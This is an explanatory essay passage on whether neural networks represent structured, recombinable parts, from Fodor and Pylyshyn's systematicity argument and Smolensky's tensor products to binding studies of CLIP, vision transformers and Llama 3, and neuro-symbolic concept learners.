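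Two simple machines show the difference between representations that have parts and representations that don't. A symbolic machine writes "A" whenever its tape contains an expression of the form "A and Q", whatever Q is. The expression "A and B" physically contains "A", so one rule covers every such case. In a simple network, one unit stands for "A and B" and excites another unit that stands for "A". The label "A and B" has parts but the unit doesn't, and the network would run the same way under any other label. Its designer could include a unit for "A and B" and leave out one for "C and B". Replacing each unit with a pattern across a hundred units would not by itself give the representation such parts, because a piece of the pattern need not stand for anything.

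The second premise is the weakest for perception, because a picture-like format offers another explanation for spatial relations, although Fodor and Pylyshyn wrote that there seemed to be none. A row of ten pixels that can hold a 3 to the left of an 8 can also hold an 8 to the left of a 3. Its parts recombine without a symbol for "left of". The argument is stronger when a creature must respond to the relation itself, whatever the objects are, because the row of pixels has no separate state for "left of" that could control a choice.

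### McCarthy and the butler's pantry

In *Epistemological Challenges for Connectionism* (1987), a commentary on Smolensky's work, AI founder John McCarthy complained that the networks he had seen represented only properties of a single fixed object. One network classified rooms by facts such as whether they contained a stove. It could not learn that a butler's pantry is the room between the kitchen and the dining room, because "between" relates three rooms. Handling that example might take an entirely different network, with nothing from the old one worth keeping.

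McCarthy recalled that vision researchers in the 1960s had wanted programs to describe scenes as well as classify them. A robot that has to pick up a connecting rod needs the rod's position and orientation, which the label "contains a connecting rod" doesn't give. He thought it very likely that a sub-symbolic system could produce such descriptions.

The complaint was fair about the networks of 1987, but it doesn't apply to the basic design of a transformer. Attention computes a number for every pair of patches or words, and that number can represent a relation between the two. A trained network may not use these numbers to represent relations between objects, though.

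### Red squares and blue circles

Even a network that detects every property in a scene needs a way to record which properties go together. Suppose it uses these lists of two numbers:

- red = [1, 2] and blue = [3, 1]
- square = [0.6, 0.8] and circle = [0.8, −0.6]

Adding the lists loses the pairing of color and shape, just as it lost the order of the cup and the book. A red square with a blue circle adds up to [5.4, 3.2], and so does a blue square with a red circle.

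In 1990, Smolensky proposed a solution he called the tensor product representation. For each object, the network takes the outer product of the colour and the shape, which means it multiplies every number in the colour's list by every number in the shape's list and arranges the results in a grid. It then adds the grids together.

| | Grid (rows separated by a semicolon) |
|---|---|
| red × square | [0.6, 0.8; 1.2, 1.6] |
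| blue × circle | [2.4, −1.8; 0.8, −0.6] |
| Sum: red square and blue circle | [3.0, −1.0; 2.0, 1.0] |
| Sum: blue square and red circle | [2.6, 1.8; 2.2, −0.4] |

The two scenes now have different codes. To find the colour of the square, the network multiplies each row of the grid by the list for *square* and adds. For the first scene, this gives

[3.0 × 0.6 − 1.0 × 0.8, 2.0 × 0.6 + 1.0 × 0.8] = [1, 2],

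which is red. The same operation on the second scene gives [3, 1], which is blue. In general, if *c*ᵢ is the colour and *s*ᵢ the shape of object *i*, the scene is *M* = Σᵢ *c*ᵢ*s*ᵢᵀ, and *M**s*ⱼ returns *c*ⱼ.

The result is exact because the lists for *square* and *circle* have length 1 and are at right angles. If the second shape were an oval with the list [0.8, 0.6], multiplying by *square* would return the square's colour plus 96 per cent of the oval's. The network can correct for this overlap if no shape's list is a weighted sum of the others, but the correction gets more sensitive to noise as the lists become more alike.

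Shape is also a poor choice of label when a scene contains two squares, since the operation then returns the sum of their colours. Using position as the label avoids this problem, but the grid is large. A hundred numbers for colour and a hundred for position make a grid of 10,000 numbers, and adding a third property of the same size makes it a million.

### Are the parts really there?

According to *Connectionism and the language of thought*, some connectionists replied to Fodor and Pylyshyn that the supposed regularities of thought were spurious, while Smolensky accepted the challenge and tried to meet it with models that were not symbolic in the classical sense. His main attempt was the tensor product.

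Fodor and the philosopher Brian McLaughlin rejected it in 1990. When a symbolic machine stores LEFT-OF(cup, book), the token for the cup is physically present and can have effects. But in the grid for the red square and the blue circle, the red square contributes 0.6 to the top left number and the blue circle contributes 2.4, and the network holds only the total, 3.0. Other pairs add up to the same grid, such as [3, 2] with [1, 0] and [−1, 1] with [0, 1]. Fodor and McLaughlin concluded that the parts are not really there, so they cannot cause or explain what the network does. They added that showing how a network *could* be systematic is not enough, because a designer could just as easily build one that represents red squares but not red circles, and a theory of mind has to explain why minds are never like that.

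Smolensky answered that parts can explain a network's behaviour without causing it. Only activations and weights cause anything in a network. But when a network multiplies its grid by the list for *square*, it returns the square's colour, whatever that colour is, even if it has never processed a square of that colour. Explaining why requires mentioning colours, shapes and how the grid combines them.

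Smolensky is more convincing in the first dispute. Requiring each part to have its own place in the machine, like a symbol on a tape, rules out his proposal by definition. It matters more whether changing one part changes the behaviour in the way we would expect from that part. The second objection is stronger, because the mathematics shows only that binding is possible in a network. But if ordinary training reliably produced such structure, what the network learned could explain systematicity, even if its design did not guarantee it.

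McCoy and colleagues found that training often produces symbolic structure when the task needs it. They trained several kinds of network to copy, reverse or interleave lists of letters, then replaced each network's internal code for a list with a tensor product built from letters and positions. Averaged over repeated runs, the networks still produced the whole correct output at least 97 per cent of the time for every combination of design and task. A code that recorded the letters without their positions failed badly. But when the researchers trained networks to sort lists alphabetically, which makes the original order irrelevant, the code without positions worked well.

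McCoy and colleagues could also edit the structure in language models. Given "the clever doctor helped the lawyer", they changed the internal code so that "clever" described the other person, and the model behaved as if it had read "the doctor helped the clever lawyer". Their tests concern the form of the finished code, and they do not suggest that networks compute outer products step by step. The tests all use letters, words or other discrete inputs, whose parts a person can list in advance, whereas a photograph does not come with a list of its parts.

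### Why CLIP mixes up colours and shapes

CLIP, which learned from photographs, is the best-known case of failed binding. Studies from 2022 and 2023 found that it recognised red, blue, squares and circles but often could not tell which caption paired them correctly. It was also poor at distinguishing a normal caption from the same caption with its words reordered. CLIP's training does not penalise these failures when no other caption in the batch mentions the same things.

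*CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) reports that linear probes could recover which attribute belonged to which object from either the image embedding or the text embedding alone. The pairing was lost only when image and text were compared, much as the difference between left and right often was.

Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh (2026) found in *How can embedding models bind concepts?* that CLIP's embedding of a scene with two objects is roughly the sum of one embedding for each object. When they subtracted the embedding for a red cube and added the one for a blue cube, the result behaved like an embedding of the altered scene. The probes work because "red cube" and "blue cube" are separate items in the sum.

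They then asked how CLIP combines *red* and *cube* into *red cube*. They trained small networks to predict CLIP's scene embeddings from lists of properties and tested them on combinations left out of training. The predicted embeddings usually showed which colours and shapes were present, but for images they identified the correct combination less than 20 per cent of the time, regardless of the predicting network's size. CLIP seems to learn combinations one by one, like the entries in Fodor and Pylyshyn's phrase book. Its image and text networks each learn their own set, so their embeddings may not match for a combination that was rare in training.

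This failure comes from what CLIP learned, and other networks of the same general type do better. Uselis and colleagues trained pairs of transformers on artificial scenes and tested them only on objects whose combinations of properties had never appeared in training. When there were 400 possible objects, the networks needed to train on about half of them before they could bind new combinations accurately, but with 2,500 or more they needed only about 30 per cent. In the networks that succeeded, the embedding was close to a sum of the properties plus a term that multiplied them together. Across about 500 trained networks, those with a clearer multiplicative structure handled new combinations better.

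The tensor product also relies on multiplication. The networks had not reproduced Smolensky's grid, but they had learned the same kind of operation. Most of the scenes were lists of discrete codes, though the researchers found similar results with simple images.

CLIP-type models have improved since, but unevenly. *Cross-Modal Masked Compositional Concept Modeling for Enhancing Visio-Linguistic Compositionality* (2026) describes further training that raised CLIP's score by 21.9 per cent on word order and 14.4 per cent on relations, but by only 5.8 per cent on matching attributes to objects. Earlier attempts showed the same pattern. For models that reduce a whole scene to a single embedding, pairing a colour with the right shape remains harder than handling word order or relations.

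### Which patches belong together?

A vision transformer keeps a separate list of numbers for each patch until the end, so it could represent an object as a set of patches that belong together. *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?* (Li, Salehi and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training probes to predict whether two patches came from the same object.

The probe had to compare the patches. Suppose one number in each patch's list is +1 for patches of the cup and −1 for patches of the book. A probe that adds the two numbers gets 2 for two cup patches, −2 for two book patches and 0 for a mixed pair. No single threshold separates the matching pairs from the mixed one. A probe that multiplies gets 1 for both kinds of matching pair and −1 for the mixed pair. Li and colleagues used a version of this for whole lists:

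P(same object) = σ(*x*ᵀ*W*₁ᵀ*W*₂*y* + *b*),

where *x* and *y* are the lists for the two patches, and training fits *W*₁, *W*₂ and *b*. It beat an additive probe clearly from the middle layers on. Attention also multiplies one patch's numbers by another's, so the network has the means to use the same information.

Always answering "different" would have been right for 72.6 per cent of pairs. The table gives the probe's accuracy at each network's best layer.

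| Network | Learned from | Accuracy (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-Large | Images | 90.2 |
| Supervised network | Images and category labels | 84.2 |
| CLIP | Images and captions | 82.9 |
| Masked autoencoder | Images, by filling in pixels | 76.3 |

This kind of binding evidently doesn't require captions, since the best network used none. The transformer design doesn't guarantee it either, since the masked autoencoder did little better than the baseline. Matching two crops of a photograph probably rewards a network for keeping an object's parts together, while filling in a pixel depends more on neighboring pixels.

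In one test, Li and colleagues gave DINOv2 a picture of two identical red cars, a red car of another make and a red boat. The network's early layers grouped patches with similar surfaces, including parts of the boat. Its middle layers separated the individual objects, even the identical cars. Its later layers increasingly grouped all the red cars together, a shift from representing individual objects towards representing the category "car".

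Li and colleagues also took the component of each patch's list that the probe relied on and shuffled it among the patches. A measure of how well the network's output can be used to outline individual objects fell from 35.1 to 28.2 per cent, and the DINO loss rose from 0.618 to 0.675. This suggests that the network uses the information, although shuffling may have disturbed other things too. The researchers do not claim to have established a causal link with performance on later tasks.

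They describe the result as symbolic knowledge emerging in a network. The evidence for that is weaker than the evidence for binding. If a network had a token for the cup and attached it to all the cup's patches, two patches at opposite ends would be as firmly linked as two neighbours. Singal (2026), in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, found that they are not. For patches of the same object at a distance *d*, the probability that the probe judged them to be the same object was close to

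*P*(*d*) = *a*e^(−*d*/*λ*) + *c*.

The first term fades with distance, leaving *c*. In DINOv3, the probability fell from 0.69 for the nearest pairs to 0.44 for those more than 15 patches apart, and *λ* was about 5.5 patches. The probe did worst on large objects. On another collection of photographs, it correctly linked 97.5 per cent of pairs within objects of two to four patches, but only 61.6 per cent within objects of 64 patches or more. CLIP showed a similar decline with distance.

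The probe also confused two objects of the same class more often than two of different classes, by 12 to 13 percentage points. Simple similarity between the patches explained less than half of this gap. Singal concludes that the network combines local information about which patches belong together with weaker, long-range information about what kind of object is present. The decline appeared with all three types of probe, though its size varied.

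This way of representing objects is useful, and for a small cup it would work nearly as well as a token. But unlike a symbol, it is a matter of degree. A person looking at a long train does not become less sure that the two ends belong to one train just because they are far apart.

### Learning to recombine

Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument concerns new combinations, which networks handled badly for a long time. In 2018, Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni reported that networks that had learned "walk twice" and "jump" usually failed on "jump twice". In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (2023), they showed that a different training routine could largely fix this in a standard transformer.

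The experiment used an invented language whose words stand for coloured circles or for operations on them. If "dax" means a red circle, "lug" a blue one, and "dax fep" three red ones, then "lug fep" should mean three blue ones. The network trained on many thousands of short lessons. The meanings changed from one lesson to the next, so instead of memorising them, the network had to learn how to work them out from a few examples and recombine them. On a new set of words, it gave the systematic answer about four times in five, about as often as people did. It failed when the answer had to be longer than those in training, or when a sentence had an unfamiliar structure.

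This network learned to be systematic without built-in symbols or rules. Lake and Baroni's result meets part of Fodor and McLaughlin's demand because it gives a reason why a learner would become systematic, namely that it had met many situations in which only recombination worked. Children may face similar pressure, though they don't receive thousands of lessons in which the words change meaning every time.

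The behaviour leaves open what happens inside. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, examined the language model Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters. They gave it two triples of arbitrary words that followed a pattern, either ABA or ABB, and the first two words of a third triple. After "cup dog cup" and "sun pen sun", for example, the correct continuation of "tree fox" is "tree". The model was right 95 per cent of the time. They found three groups of attention heads (a head is one of the attention operations that run side by side in a layer):

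1. In early layers, some heads compare the words in each triple and record the role of the last one, A or B.
2. In middle layers, others use the roles in the earlier triples to predict the role that comes next.
3. In late layers, a third group finds the word that has this role in the unfinished triple.

The researchers tested whether the first two groups represent roles by building pairs of prompts in which the same word filled role A in one and role B in the other. Copying the activity of these heads from one prompt to the other pushed the model towards the answer for the other rule. Disabling any of the three groups quickly ruined the model's performance, while disabling other heads in the same layers did far less damage.

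This looks much like symbol processing, in which a program refers to a thing by a variable and later retrieves its value. But the heads' records of A and B also contained traces of the particular words. Yang and colleagues therefore think the model approximates the procedure, which might explain why language models sometimes reason better about familiar content.

A follow-up by Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, asked what produces such mechanisms. They trained small networks from scratch on a similar task with only one complete triple. For each rule, they averaged the network's internal states at the triple's last word over many prompts. They then took a new ABA prompt, subtracted the ABA average from its state and added the ABB average:

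*z* ← *z* − *e*_ABA + *e*_ABB.

If the network represents the rule separately from the words, it should now give the ABB answer. After training on 200 different examples, it almost never did, and after 100,000 it always did. With a vocabulary of 100 words, 5 per cent of its answers switched to ABB after training on two rules, and 95 per cent after training on ten. The variety of the training data mattered much more than the network's design. A plain network without attention switched every time if its training was varied enough.

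Networks relied on shortcuts when the training data allowed them. Some networks were trained on words that always played the same role, so that "cup" might only ever be an A. Of these, the ones trained on a small vocabulary did well on ordinary test questions but failed when the roles were reversed.

At the position Li and Webb altered, the network had to distinguish only two rules, which a single internal switch could do. A switched answer therefore shows that the network represents the rule separately from the words, but not that it has many parts it could combine in new ways. Their networks also reproduced only the first of the three groups of heads, and applied the rule to the new words by another method.

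All this work used words, but a related 2026 study of vision-language models by Rim Assouel and colleagues found that the models track objects with a kind of position-based index that doesn't depend on what each object looks like. They traced some errors in pairing colours with shapes to failures of this index. Something like a symbol for "the thing over there" may therefore develop in the language model after it receives the patches, even if the vision network encodes only a graded measure of which patches belong together.

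### A perfect score on unfamiliar games

If networks could not represent relations and rules, they should do badly on puzzles that depend almost entirely on relations and rules. ARC-AGI-3, the third in a series of tests that the researcher François Chollet began in 2019, consists of small games on a coloured grid. The player receives no instructions and has to experiment to find out what the objects are, what each move does and how to win.

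In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported that the model had scored 99.9 per cent on the ARC Prize Foundation's test, compared with 7.8 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Greg Kamradt of the foundation said that GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of the levels. OpenAI had changed two general settings for the run, so the new model may not account for the whole gap in scores.

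The score shows that a system built on a neural network can discover unfamiliar rules and apply them as efficiently as people do. It shows very little about how the system represents those rules internally, because a model could get the same score using exact symbols, approximate ones or neither. Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that a network that reliably behaved systematically would be implementing symbols, so the score doesn't contradict their view. The model can also write out its reasoning, so it may keep a rule such as "blue blocks push red ones" as a sentence, outside its internal states.

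It is even weaker evidence about perception, because the games supply each scene as a grid of whole numbers, one for the colour of each cell, so a model can play without processing an image. Like the perfect line drawings that the early vision programs needed, the grid provides discrete parts that would otherwise have to be extracted from light.

### A network that sees and a program that answers

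Engineers can build symbolic structure into a system instead of waiting for it to emerge. The Neuro-Symbolic Concept Learner, which Jiayuan Mao and colleagues presented in 2019, uses a neural network to find the objects in a picture and a program to answer questions about them, such as "What colour is the thing left of the cube?"

1. An object detector finds the three objects, and a network gives each one an embedding.
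2. Another network translates the question into a short program: find the cube, find what is left of it, report its colour.
3. To find the cube, the system compares the part of each embedding that concerns shape with a learned embedding for *cube*. If *s* is the similarity, the probability is σ((*s* − 0.2)/0.1). A similarity of 0.5 gives 0.95, and a similarity of −0.1 gives 0.05.
4. To find what is left of it, the system multiplies these probabilities by learned probabilities for "left of". If object 1 is a cube with probability 0.95 and object 2 is to its left with probability 0.9, object 2 gets about 0.86.
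5. The system compares the colour part of object 2's embedding with the embeddings for *red*, *blue* and so on, and reports the best match.

The program's steps are symbolic, but they pass on probabilities. The system therefore doesn't have to decide early whether an uncertain object is a cube, and so avoids the kind of firm, early decisions that ruined line labelling. Because the answer changes smoothly with the embeddings, the error in a wrong answer can be used to adjust them. This let Mao and colleagues train the system on pictures, questions and answers, without telling it which object was the cube or which program to write. They started with simple questions about single objects and moved on to relations and longer questions.

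They tested it on CLEVR, a collection of computer-drawn scenes with cubes, spheres and cylinders. With all the training data it answered 99.2 per cent of questions correctly, about the same as the best ordinary networks. With a tenth of the data it still scored 98.9 per cent, while a leading network called MAC fell from 98.9 to 67.3. The system needs less data because its concepts are reusable parts of the kind Fodor and Pylyshyn described. Once it has learned *cube*, the same embedding works in every question about cubes, and it doesn't have to learn "left of" separately for each pair of objects.

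However, some of that saving came from work people had done beforehand. They had trained the object detector on scenes with marked objects and written the list of operations that programs could use. CLEVR suits such a list because its objects have only three shapes, eight colours, two sizes and two materials. On a set of questions about ordinary photographs, the system scored about 44 per cent, slightly below MAC's 46. Photographs contain shadows, crowds and half-open doors, and it is unclear how many objects these count as or which operations would describe them.

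Later systems replaced the hand-made parts with large trained models. In LEFT, a 2023 system from Joy Hsu, Mao and colleagues, a language model writes a program in a general logical notation, and the system learns to recognize the concepts the program names. The same executor runs programs for pictures, three-dimensional scenes, human movement and robot control. In VisProg and ViperGPT, from about the same time, a language model writes code that calls pretrained vision networks, so they can answer questions about ordinary photographs without further training. If one of those networks misses an object, the program usually can't detect the error. Models that now inspect pictures by writing Python can look at the result and try again.

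In all of these systems, symbolic processing comes after perception. The Concept Learner's embedding of a cube is a list of numbers from an ordinary vision network, and the system uses symbols to organise what it does with those numbers. Its success is good evidence that explicit parts and rules help a machine answer questions about relations, but it gives no reason to think that the machine needed them to find the cube.

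### Implementing symbols or approximating them

Fodor and Pylyshyn could describe many of these results as networks learning to implement symbols, while Smolensky could say that symbols describe the networks' behaviour only approximately. The two accounts lead to different predictions about the mistakes the networks will make.

A system that implements symbols treats everything that fills the same role alike. If it can find the colour of the square, it does so equally well whether the colour is common or rare and whether the shapes in the scene are similar or different. An approximate system makes more mistakes where patterns overlap or where training provided few examples. By this test, the vision transformers studied by Li and colleagues and by Singal are approximate, since distance and class both affect whether the network treats two patches as one object. Llama 3 is closer to a symbolic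 system on the ABA task, but its variables still carry traces of particular words, which is evidence against an exact implementation. Some of McCoy and colleagues' small networks are closer still. In ten networks trained to reverse lists, replacing the internal code with a tensor product preserved at least 99.98 per cent of the outputs.

Researchers can use such replacements to make the test more precise, by removing everything from a network's state that the symbolic description leaves out and checking whether the behaviour changes. If it stays the same over a wide range of inputs, what they removed is like small voltage variations in a computer, which don't affect its calculations. If the behaviour changes in regular ways, the symbolic description has missed part of how the network works.

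Failures on longer problems are harder to interpret. Lake and Baroni's network failed when answers had to be longer than in training, which suggests that it had not learned a fully general rule. But people also lose track of long sentences, which Fodor and Pylyshyn attribute to limited memory. They point out that people often do better with more time or with pencil and paper, as we would expect if they already know the rule and lack only the time or memory to apply it. A network could be tested the same way, by giving it somewhere to store intermediate results, without further training, and checking whether it can then handle the longer cases.
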